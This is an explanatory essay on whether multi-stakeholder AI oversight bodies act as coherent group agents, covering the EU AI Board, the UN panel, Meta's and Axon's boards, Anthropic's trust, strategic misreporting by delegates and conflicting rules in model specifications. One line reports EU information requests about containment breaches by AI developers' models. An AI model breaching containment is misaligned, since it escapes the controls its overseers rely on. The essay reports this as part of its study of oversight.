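Moen's comparison covers the first two columns, where the choice of rule makes no difference. He concludes that the members' preferences determine the outcome, but the third column shows that the rule also matters when the two delegates want different things. Moen can still explain the outcome at the level of individuals by treating the rule as part of the delegates' environment.

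Moen's argument about agendas is less convincing. Suppose the company's delegate decides what the panel votes on. If the panel votes on the conditions and orders a delay, Moen would infer that the delegate cared most about the finding of harm. If the panel votes only on the delay and rejects it, he would infer that the delegate cared most about the ruling. Because his explanation can fit either result, it can't predict which will occur unless we have separate evidence of what the delegate wanted. In any case, the charter sets the release panel's agenda.

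Pettit, too, holds that members remain ultimately in charge of a group agent. When he calls a group autonomous, he means only that its judgments don't follow its members' views question by question. This settles part of the disagreement, but not whether group agency is indispensable.

The answer depends partly on what outsiders can know. Someone who knew all the delegates' beliefs, motives and expectations might predict every ruling without mentioning the panel's judgments. A developer planning next year's model doesn't know all this, and may not even know who the delegates will be. If the panel reliably follows its charter and earlier findings whoever attends, the developer can predict rulings much better from those than from what it knows about the delegates. For List, this would be evidence that the panel is an agent. Moen would call the panel a "theoretical fiction", Pettit's term for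 a group that people treat as an agent only to explain or predict what its members do together. He notes that international-relations scholars say that a country wants to cut defence spending and believes its rival will do the same, usually without thinking that the country really is an agent.

Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, responds to the argument that a corporation must have attitudes of its own because it outlasts the people who work for it. He offers what he calls a deflationary account, in which people collectively accept that whoever holds a role has a certain function, and the holder performs it partly by deliberately exercising their own agency. On this view, when a new official takes the government seat on the release panel, the role continues, but the official is the one who acts.

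Moen and Ludwig both deny that a group has a mind of its own. Both can accept that treating it as an agent often works, and Moen says that it can be useful. Flanagan accepts that groups have intentions and act on them, but thinks that these intentions are derived from members' attitudes by a rule and may not fit together. None of these views gives a developer a reason to ignore the panel's past decisions, but they do give it a reason to watch the delegates too, because their motives can sometimes make the panel's behaviour baffling.

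Moen describes such a case. Suppose all three delegates believe that the model could do serious harm, but two of them want above all to avoid a delay. Neither knows how the other will vote on safeguards, so as a precaution both deny that the model could do serious harm. The panel then adopts a finding that every member thinks is false. When a person holds a false belief, it is usually because the evidence was misleading or hard to get, but everyone on this panel had the evidence and understood it. An outsider can explain the panel's mistake only by looking at what the two delegates wanted, not at the panel as a whole.

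### Watching a body and questioning it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that requires only observation. An observer takes the "intentional stance" towards something by supposing that it has beliefs and goals, and predicting what it will do on that basis. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an agent. A volcano fails the test because physical causes explain its behaviour better. According to Moen, List treats passing this test as good evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as all there is to agency.

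Committees are difficult to test like this because they act so rarely. A robot can right hundreds of fallen bottles in an afternoon, whereas an oversight body may issue a few rulings a year. Most of those rulings will also be uninformative, because a panel that resolves conflicts between its judgments behaves like one that only counts votes unless the votes produce such a conflict. This happens in six of the release panel's 64 combinations.

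Suppose an outsider thinks the panel is equally likely to be one that only counts votes or one that resolves its conflicts. If all 64 combinations are equally likely for each model, and the models are independent, a panel that only counts votes has a 37% chance of getting through ten models without a contradiction. After seeing ten consistent sets of findings and rulings, the outsider should therefore be about 73% confident that the panel resolves its conflicts. Reaching 95% would take 30 consistent sets. Even then, one delegate with consistent views might have been settling every question, which would also prevent contradictions. If the same three people had attended throughout, the outsider also couldn't tell whether the panel's judgments could survive a change of delegates.

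Pettit has argued that engaging with a group, by asking for its reasons and holding it to its word, is what justifies us in treating it as an agent. This can be much quicker than watching the group, because a developer can describe a hard case and ask how the panel would decide it instead of waiting for one to arise. The developer can also ask how a new ruling fits with an old one.

Asking members for their reasons can show that a majority agrees only on the answer, which the vote alone would not reveal. Two delegates might both find that a model could do serious harm, one because it helps with biological weapons and the other because it helps with hacking, while each dismisses the other's worry. O'Madagain thinks a group can reasonably agree on an action for different motives, but that its rationality is in doubt when it settles a question of fact on reasons that contradict each other.

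Outsiders can hold a group agent to its word because it can commit itself. It cannot excuse itself by saying that it misread its own mind. Pettit adds that it can pledge an intention, and so give up the excuse of having changed its mind as well. It can do this if others' trust is valuable enough to keep it to its plan. For example, the release panel might pledge to rule on every model within 30 days so that developers submit their models early. On Pettit's view, it could not pledge to go on believing that a particular model is dangerous, because the prospect of a reward can sustain an intention but not a belief. A developer that wants certainty should therefore ask the panel to commit to a procedure instead of a finding.

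Engagement can't be a requirement for agency in general, since the bottle-righting robot is an agent and answers no questions. Good answers aren't enough either, because a skilled press officer could explain the panel's rulings well without influencing the next one. An outsider needs to get an answer and then see whether the panel acts on it.

### Five checks

The following checks draw on both ways of recognising an agent. They combine conditions that List and Pettit set out separately or together, and no single author proposes them as a list. A fictionalist like Moen could also use them to judge when it is safe to treat a body as if it were an agent.

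1. Does the body keep a record of its commitments? Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma, and must respond by imposing reason on its judgments as a group. It can't do that with judgments it has forgotten. The best evidence is a later ruling that cites an earlier one and follows it, or explains why not. An archive that nobody consults doesn't count.

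2. Does it have a procedure for removing conflicts? This comes from the straw-vote procedure in Pettit's later paper, where he warns that a group whose members all refuse to revise their votes fails as a group and may have to dissolve. An outsider can look for a rule about what happens when a proposed ruling contradicts the record, and ask whether the body has ever used it.

3. Do outvoted members comply? Pettit requires members to go along with the group knowingly, though not willingly, so complaints are no evidence against agency. What matters is how members act in the body's name after losing a vote, and this has to include the most powerful of them. If the government's delegate has never lost, the other delegates' obedience may only show that the government runs the panel.

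4. Can it act on its judgments? This is the last of List's three conditions for agency. A body may have its own staff and legal powers, or rely on someone else who has agreed to carry out its rulings. In the second case, the test is what happens when that party dislikes a ruling.

5. Does it answer when challenged? This draws on Pettit's claim that group agents can make and honour commitments. The answer has to come from the body itself, and not from three delegates giving three explanations. It should also give the questioner something to hold the body to in the next case.

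Founders can satisfy the first two conditions on paper before the body first meets. The body can satisfy the third only after each member has lost a vote it badly wanted to win, which could take years if the body is new and cautious.

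## Which existing AI bodies meet the conditions?

The European Union, the United Nations, Meta, Axon and Anthropic have each set up at least one body to oversee AI or the companies that make or use it. These bodies can fall short on the five checks in two ways that are easy to confuse. A body may be inconsistent, with judgments that conflict with one another, or it may be consistent but lack power, so that others ignore its judgments.

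It is easier for an outsider to see that a body lacks power than that it faced a discursive dilemma. Establishing the dilemma requires the members' votes on each separate question, which oversight bodies rarely publish. An odd-looking ruling is not enough, because the members may all have followed the same odd reasoning.

### The EU's AI Board and the bodies around it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides oversight among several bodies. Each of the 27 member states sends one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once, according to the law's current text on the *Article 65* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office provides the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda but has no vote. Companies and civil society sit in a separate advisory forum, and independent experts sit on a scientific panel.

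| | Who sits on it | How it decides | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative of each of 27 governments | Consensus if possible, otherwise a simple majority | Advise the Commission and governments |
| AI Office | Commission staff | Within the Commission | Seek information from developers and evaluate models |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | A majority for an alert, a third for an information request | Advise the AI Office and warn it about models |
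| Advisory forum | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones | Its own rules, which it adopted in November 2026 | Advise the Commission and the Board |

Under the European Artificial Intelligence Board's (2024) rules of procedure, the chair can declare a document agreed unless a member objects. Any member can demand a formal vote, in which approval requires a simple majority of the members, or 14 governments. The Board can also decide in writing, and a government that misses the deadline counts as agreeing. In principle, 13 governments could object to a document, the other 14 could fail to reply, and the Board would adopt a text that no government had voted for. On Pettit's account, this would still be the Board's view because its members accept the procedure, but a developer would be unwise to assume that many governments would defend it.

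The Board publishes minutes, but they don't show how members divided. The minutes of the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), held that March, repeatedly record decisions as taken by consensus. Members agreed at the same meeting that anyone who wanted their position in the minutes would have to ask. The 2024 rules also include no step for comparing a draft opinion with earlier ones, so although the Board keeps a record, it has no formal procedure for removing conflicts between its opinions.

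The Board has been slow to change those rules. The rules set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for settling how the Board would choose its chair, and in March 2025 the Board set up a sub-group to review them. That November, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reported that governments had failed to agree on the changes in time for their next meeting. The Board endorsed new rules only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The new rules replace the rotating chair with a chair elected by members for two years, and they apply from the next meeting, which the Commission expects in March 2027. The delay shows how a body that prefers consensus can leave even its own procedures unsettled, though the Board did not contradict itself.

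One of the Board's main published judgments concerns a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. In August 2025 the European Commission and the Board found the code adequate, so developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. The Commission lists a similar finding from July 2026 about a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

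A finding that the general-purpose code is adequate covers its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, because the Board could hardly call the whole code adequate if it thought one of them wasn't. Suppose that nine governments had rejected the first chapter, another nine the second, and the last nine the third. Each chapter would have passed by 18 votes to nine, although all 27 governments had a reason to reject the code. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an announcement that the Board found the code adequate can't rule it out. Developers also can't learn from it which chapter governments are least sure about.

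The Board can only advise, and enforcement falls to the Commission. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission would gain the power to demand access to frontier models, with 36 people in its evaluation unit. So even if the Board consistently judged a model dangerous, its judgment would affect the developer only if the Commission or a national authority acted on it.

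### An alert with two possible grounds

The scientific panel has somewhat more influence than its advisory status suggests. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and may not work for an AI provider. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows a majority of the panel to send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. If a third of the members support it, an expert in charge of one of the panel's tasks can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse the request.

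Twenty experts can therefore ask for evidence about a model even if the other 40 see no need for it. This lower threshold creates no inconsistency, because asking for evidence does not commit the panel to a conclusion.

An alert commits the scientific panel to a view about a model. The panel can issue one if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

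Suppose 20 experts suspect only that the model poses a concrete risk, 20 suspect only that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, and 20 suspect neither. A vote on the alert passes 40 to 20, but a separate vote on each ground fails 20 to 40. The alert must include a justification, and two thirds of the panel would reject whichever ground it gave.

The choice of ground could also affect what the Commission does next. After an alert, it can request documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes, or it can begin classifying the model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. A panel member worried about a concrete risk may want an evaluation soon, while one who thinks the model meets the general conditions may want it classified. The panel could avoid sending a confusing alert by voting on the grounds as well as the alert, and by agreeing beforehand what to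 do if the votes conflict.

The panel's early work has not required a joint judgment of this kind. In October and November 2026, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every containment breach by the companies' models, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. A panel can assemble a list of questions from its members' separate suggestions, so these contributions are little evidence of whether the panel can form a view of its own. But they do show that it can influence what a developer has to answer, as long as the AI Office cooperates.

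### A forum with two voices

The advisory forum is the most clearly multi-stakeholder of the EU bodies. Its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among businesses, smaller and larger firms (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Commission chose the 174 appointed members from more than 700 applicants. The permanent members are the EU's fundamental rights agency, its cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations (FRA, 2026).

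In November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes one as representing the forum's non-commercial views and the other its commercial views. This is a sensible way to ensure the Commission hears from both sides, but a group agent needs one agreed source of statements about what it thinks. If the co-chairs told the Commission different things about AI companions, one of the topics on which the AI Office wants advice, neither would have misreported the forum's view.

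The forum can also write joint opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them. It might become more like an agent if it did so regularly and treated its earlier opinions as commitments. But it needs this less than the release panel does, because it is an advisory body and the Commission can act consistently even when its advisers disagree.

### Was the 2026 postponement an inconsistency?

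The AI Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices.

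A body can openly withdraw a commitment without being inconsistent, and the legislators did so by amending the law itself, so the old date and the new one were never in force together. A company that had spent two years preparing for August 2026 might well still call the change inconsistent. A text from the Council of the EU attributes the change to delays in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Parts of the process were also public. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament approved the deal by 93 votes to four, with 15 abstentions.

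The amendment took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original duties would have applied. If the talks had run over, the EU could have had a law in force that its own institutions had agreed to postpone. Regulators who then declined to enforce it would have been acting against a commitment that was still in effect.

An open revision can still be a bad one. The Commission had requested the standards, so the EU had some control over the delay. If legislators postponed the duties again whenever the date came near, each amendment would be consistent with the law at the time, but companies would stop planning around the dates.

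None of this counts for or against the AI Board, because the Board did not make the decision. In March 2026, the Cypriot government, which then chaired the Council, updated the Board on the negotiations (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). The governments on the Board also sit in the Council, where they help make law, but that is a different body with different rules.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

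In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with a single resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and produces a yearly report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

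This arrangement resembles the distributed premise-based procedure, in which specialists decide the premises and the conclusion is deduced from them, but it omits the deduction. The scientific panel might report that a kind of model could do serious harm and that users can get past its safeguards, but no UN rule turns those findings into an instruction to delay a release. The scientific panel can't contradict itself as the release panel did, because it makes no ruling that could conflict with its findings.

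The panel could still contradict itself about facts. In one year's report it might accept a forecast of AI progress, and in the next it might dismiss a danger that the forecast implies. A scientific body can avoid some of these conflicts by reporting that its members disagree, though its judgments are then consistent but incomplete. The panel's members took their seats only in 2026, so it has not yet published enough annual reports for anyone to check whether later ones openly correct earlier ones.

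At the Dialogue, governments don't vote on conclusions. The co-chairs write a summary that reports opinions governments already hold, for example that some want binding limits on AI and others do not. This makes the Dialogue a forum rather than an agent. The resolution requires more of the 2027 meeting, whose co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. Even then, only governments have to agree. Companies and civil society can influence the result through argument, but they have no votes.

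In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The majority could not oblige the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based, to act on the panel's findings. If the US government ignores a report, that will show that the UN bodies lack power, not that they are inconsistent.

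### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It matters to AI oversight because software makes many of those decisions and some of its cases concern AI-generated images and video. Its members include academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians. They come from different kinds of organisation, but they sit as individuals and take no instructions from an employer.

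Each case raises the connected questions of whether the post broke Meta's rules, whether removing it fits the company's stated values and international human rights standards, and whether it should stay up. A five-member panel hears the case and seeks consensus, but can decide by majority. If five members voted separately on two conditions for removing a post and on the removal itself, and each was equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of answers, their majorities would contradict one another about 15% of the time. The Board's published decisions often describe majority and minority views but do not give members' votes on each question, so we cannot infer from them that any panel has faced a discursive dilemma.

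Another risk is that two small panels will decide the same question differently. Suppose a board of 20 is divided 12 to eight on whether a certain kind of altered image should stay up. If five members are drawn at random, there is about a 30% chance that at least three come from the smaller camp. Two panels drawn separately would disagree about 42% of the time, even if no member changed their mind.

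The Board's charter reduces this risk. A panel's draft goes to all the members, and if most of them reject it, a new panel rehears the case. In the example, this review would let the 12 members stop a panel that happened to be drawn from the other eight. The charter also gives earlier decisions "precedential value" and treats them as highly persuasive when the facts and policies are similar. Of the five bodies, the Board has the most developed procedure for removing conflicts. But the procedure applies to whole decisions and does not require anyone to check whether a majority's separate reasons are consistent with each other.

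Some critics say the Board avoids controversial decisions and has not set out a general approach to moderating content. If they are right, its consistency is harder to test, because outsiders can't tell which differences between cases the Board would consider important. Researchers could match similar posts decided by different panels and check whether the later panel followed the earlier decision or explained why it did not.

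The Board can rule on whether a post breaks Meta's policy, but it can only advise Meta to change the policy, as a case from February 2024 shows. Someone had edited a real video of President Biden to make it look as if he had touched his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta left it up because its policy on manipulated media covered only AI-altered videos that showed people saying things they had not said. The Board agreed that the post did not break the policy, but it called the policy incoherent and advised Meta to change it. The Board did not contradict itself, because a post can comply with a policy that should be changed. Two months later, Meta announced that it would label a wider range of AI-made content.

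The Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. Its policy recommendations are not binding, so it depends on Meta for changes that would affect millions of posts. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, and the Board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. The Board could ask Meta to study the effects, but it couldn't restore the old rules.

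*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) counts the Oversight Board among the few existing ethics boards for AI companies. It divides the design of such a board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. It warns that a company can use funding to influence its board, and recommends a less direct funding arrangement. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance, so it can't respond to an unwelcome decision by cutting the next month's budget.

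### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board brought together outside experts on policing, technology and civil liberties. The board kept a public record of its advice. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In spring 2022, the board considered whether Axon should run a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The decision depended on other questions, such as whether officers would use the drone in place of a gun and whether Axon could prevent other uses of it. The board voted eight to four against the trial. It did not publish separate votes on these questions, so there is no evidence that its answers to them conflicted with the result.

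A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. It had not consulted the board about using them in schools. Within days the company paused the project and nine members of the board resigned. Schuett and colleagues report that the board had 11 members by then, although 12 people had voted on the trial.

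The board had been consistent. It had rejected only a limited trial by police and had never ruled on drones in schools, but someone who thought the limited trial too risky would need a strong new reason to support the broader plan. Axon ignored the board's judgment because the board had no power to enforce it.

The resignations also provide modest evidence of the kind needed for the third check, because they may include a member who lost the vote. Only eight people had opposed the trial, so if all nine who resigned had voted, at least one of them had voted for it. That member gave up a seat when the company bypassed the process, even though the vote had gone against them.

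Schuett and colleagues suggest several ways to make a board harder to bypass. The board should be able to call a meeting at short notice without the company's permission. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, which would be too slow when a company responds to a crisis within days. A board also needs a quorum and a voting threshold low enough for it to reach decisions, since high ones favour inaction. The company should be able to remove members only for reasons such as breaching the board's code of conduct, not because it dislikes their decisions.

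Even a well-run board may lack legal force. If a company breaks a contract to follow its board's decisions, a court will usually order compensation rather than compliance. A board without enforceable rights can still publish its decisions and hope that employees, investors or the public react. Its members can also resign, as Axon's did. Resigning can work, since Axon halted the project, but members can do it only once, and it removes the people who were willing to object. Axon later set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

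Schuett and colleagues also see a use for ethics boards whose work mostly overlaps with that of a company's directors, auditors or safety teams. They think the extra check is worthwhile when the stakes are high, provided the other teams don't become less careful because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the legal power that Axon's board lacked, but it is included only as a contrast because it is not fully a multi-stakeholder body. Its few trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude, and nobody appoints them to represent companies, governments or civil society. Anthropic chose the first trustees for their understanding of AI and its effects on society, and the trustees choose their successors.

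Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of the company's shares, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors, a number that grows over time to a majority. In May 2025, for example, the trustees appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. A court can normally enforce the trust's right to elect and remove directors because it comes from company law and not from a contract.

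The trustees make decisions about people, not about whether to delay a model. They face questions such as whether the directors are balancing profit against the public interest, whether a particular candidate would do it better, and whether to appoint that candidate. These questions are connected too, and trustees could agree on a candidate for conflicting reasons. Anthropic announces the appointments but not the trustees' votes on the reasons, so the announcements don't show whether their judgments are consistent.

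Directors then use their own judgment and owe duties to the company, so the trust can't simply tell them how to vote on a release. If the trustees wanted more caution and the directors they had chosen disagreed, the trustees could replace them, but could not reverse a release that had already happened.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Selling ordinary shares does not in itself transfer the special shares' right to elect directors. How easily investors could change that right matters more. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision applies to the listed company and requires a supermajority of all shares, the threshold would be hard to reach because many small investors never vote. If it requires only a supermajority of the votes cast, a few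 large investors might reach it together more easily.

### The five bodies compared

None of these bodies publishes votes on the separate questions behind its decisions, so none is a proven case of a discursive dilemma. Most of the failures that outsiders can document concern power. Axon bypassed its board, Meta can decline its board's advice on policy, and the EU and UN bodies depend on others to act. The two bodies in which stakeholders speak for their own side, the EU's advisory forum and the UN's Global Dialogue, cannot bind anyone. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust have some binding power, and their members sit as individuals, which probably makes it easier for them to give way to one another.

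In the table, "unclear" marks what the public record does not settle.

| | Keeps a record of commitments | Has a procedure for removing conflicts | Outvoted members comply | Can act on its judgments | Answers when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | Yes, in minutes and endorsed documents | None in the 2024 rules; unclear under the new ones | Unclear, because minutes rarely show who disagreed | Only through the Commission and governments | Partly: it publishes documents, but whether it answers objections is unclear |
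| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Too early to judge for the panel; the Dialogue has only summaries | Unclear for the panel; none needed for summaries of views | Unclear for the panel; the Dialogue holds no votes on conclusions | No | Unclear |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes, in published decisions that later panels should consider | Partly: the full Board can reject a panel's draft | Probably: minority views appear inside joint decisions | Yes on individual posts, no on policy | Yes, with written reasons |
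| Axon's ethics board (until June 2022) | Yes, in published advice | Unclear | Probably: at least one supporter of the trial seems to have resigned with its opponents | No | Yes, in public statements |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointments are public; other commitments are unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, by electing directors; the flotation's effect is unclear | Unclear |

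## What does an incoherent overseer mean for the oversight of AI?

A contradiction in a committee's records does harm only when someone exploits it, when a developer can't tell which order to follow, or when nobody will answer for the result. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Theorists have proved that, under any decision rule that meets certain conditions, members can sometimes gain by misreporting their views. Researchers have observed conflicting rules and unstable verdicts in experiments on AI models, not on committees of people. We can only guess whether an oversight body has ever let a dangerous model through because the body's judgments conflicted.

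### Misreporting a reason to change a ruling

Strategic voting is hard to blame on incoherence, because the rules that prevent contradictions often make strategic voting possible. For example, suppose each member of the release panel estimates the probability of misuse and the damage it would cause. The company estimates 2% and $20 billion, the government 6% and $12 billion, and civil society 10% and $4 billion. Under a premise-based rule, the panel multiplies the median probability by the median damage to get an expected harm of $720 million. This is above the charter's limit of $600 million, so the panel orders a delay.

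The company's delegate believes expected harm is only $400 million. He can't lower the panel's probability, because his own estimate is already the lowest. But his damage estimate is the highest, and if he pretends it is much lower, at $6.7 billion, his figure becomes the median, the panel's expected harm falls to $400 million, and the release goes ahead. Civil society's delegate also believes expected harm is $400 million, and she could bring the panel's figure down to that by cutting her stated probability to 3.3%.

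| Who misreports | Panel's probability | Panel's damage | Panel's expected harm | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6% | $12 billion | $720 million | Delay |
| Company | 6% | $6.7 billion | $400 million | Release |
| Civil society | 3.3% | $12 billion | $400 million | Release |
| Both | 3.3% | $6.7 billion | $222 million | Release |

If both do it, the panel's estimate of expected harm is little more than half the lowest figure any delegate believes. Suppose the charter also required the developer to buy insurance whenever expected harm exceeded $300 million. All three delegates think it does, but under the panel's estimate the developer would not have to buy insurance.

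Dietrich and List define such an opportunity precisely. A member can manipulate the body's answer to a question if that answer would differ from the member's own when everyone reports honestly, and the member could move it toward their own by misreporting something while the others' reports stay the same. Averages are easy to manipulate because any member can shift them by exaggerating. A median on a single question can't be manipulated this way. For example, a member whose estimate is below the median can change it only by reporting a number above it, which moves the median further from their estimate.

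Their Theorem 2 concerns rules that accept every combination of consistent judgments. If no one ever has a chance to manipulate such a rule, it must satisfy independence (the body's answer to each question depends only on members' answers to that question) and reinforcement monotonicity (the body's answers stay the same if a member changes their own answers to match them).

Without independence, a delegate would have an opportunity to manipulate. Suppose she could change the panel's figure for expected harm by changing only her answers to other questions. One set of answers gives a lower panel figure and a second set gives a higher one, while her own figure for expected harm stays the same. If her own figure is above the lower panel figure, then when she sincerely holds the first set of answers, she can raise the panel's figure by pretending to hold the second. Otherwise her own figure is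 below the higher panel figure, so when she sincerely holds the second set, she can lower the panel's figure by pretending to hold the first.

Without reinforcement monotonicity, the body could change one of its answers after a member adopted all of them. A member who sincerely held the body's original answers could then restore the lost one by lying about their views.

Theorem 3 combines this with Dietrich and List's earlier impossibility result. If the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more values, no manipulation-proof rule can satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. A manipulation-proof rule would also satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity, and no rule can satisfy all six conditions (Theorem 1).

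The theorem proves only that some combination of views will give a member an opportunity to manipulate the outcome. Whether anyone takes it depends, as Dietrich and List point out, on what members know about one another's judgments and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. The company's delegate needs a fair idea of the other two sets of estimates. He will probably have one on a standing body, where he can learn which lie would work from the same open discussion that helps members pool their evidence.

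A body can limit the damage by choosing which condition to give up. On the panel's original yes-or-no agenda, for example, the unanimity rule is consistent and can't be manipulated, because a delegate who wants a delay can do no more than vote for it, and one who opposes a delay can already veto it. But the rule gives up neutrality, so every disagreement favours release.

### Who writes the question?

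A rule that favours "no" also gives power to whoever words the question. Suppose the panel requires unanimity for a "yes", and a developer returns with a slightly altered version of a model it has already cleared. If the panel asks "Does this version need a new review?", any disagreement makes the answer "no", and the developer avoids a review. If it asks "Does the old ruling cover this version?", any disagreement also makes the answer "no", but the developer now has to wait for a review, even though the delegates' opinions are the same. A charter can fix the wording of the main question, but its drafters can't anticipate every smaller one, and the developer often writes the first draft of those in its application.

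The developer can also influence the order of the questions by timing its requests, which matters when earlier judgments bind later ones.

Members have similar opportunities. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of group deliberation, notes that participants could choose their agendas and change them during the discussion to steer the group towards a decision they prefer, but it leaves the analysis of such tactics to later work. Wording and order certainly can change a result, but it is unknown how often anyone uses them deliberately to influence bodies that govern AI.

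### Rules that cannot all be obeyed

An overseer may also write rules for AI systems to follow. The best evidence about conflicts between such rules comes from model specifications, documents that describe how a developer's models should behave and that developers use in training. These documents come from companies rather than multi-stakeholder bodies, but they show what happens when many sensible rules apply to the same case.

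In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts systematically. They paired values from a list of more than 3,000, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice, and had AI models write requests in which the two conflicted. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

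Researchers put more than 300,000 requests to 12 leading models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the models' answers diverged substantially.

The researchers then tested whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification, as judged by a majority vote of three AI evaluators. In a random sample of the requests, all five models failed on 1.1% of them. Among requests where the models disagreed strongly with one another, all five failed on 5.1%. Across finer levels of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% for the requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% for those with the most.

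When five models give quite different answers and none of them passes, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, since one would otherwise expect at least one to pass. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found direct contradictions. For example, the specification told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. If a request could serve either legitimate research or an attack, a model broke one of these principles whether it helped or refused.

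The evaluators also applied the same rules differently. When a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established science was not factual. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48% as problematic and the other two evaluators flagged about 36% each. Agreement among the three was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

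These percentages don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke them. They also come from 2025 models and one company's document. Five models from the same company might share a fault unrelated to the rules, but anyone can see the contradictions in the text by reading it.

A developer that receives contradictory rules must break one of them, and will presumably choose the one that is cheaper to break. The company then makes a decision that should have been the overseer's. The release panel would also leave a decision to developers if it let a model's release go ahead but kept both of its findings against the model on record. One developer might read the findings and strengthen its safeguards, while another might read only the ruling and change nothing.

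### The same rule, alone and in a crowd

Conflicts can arise even when no two rules contradict each other. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies "judge models", which developers use to check whether an AI system's behaviour breaks a set of rules. The study concerns one model reading rules one at a time and together, not a committee that votes.

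They gave six judge models 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's specification, and 500 scenarios. Each model judged each scenario against every rule separately, and also against all the rules at once. Since breaking one rule breaks the set, the two methods should agree. If 1 stands for a violation, 0 for none and ½ for unsure, then

verdict on the whole set = the highest verdict on any single rule

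Liao and colleagues counted a scenario as inconsistent whenever this equation failed. With two rules picked at random, it failed in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios, depending on the model. With all 57 rules, it failed in 40% to 80%.

In one scenario, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI system replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it was given all the rules.

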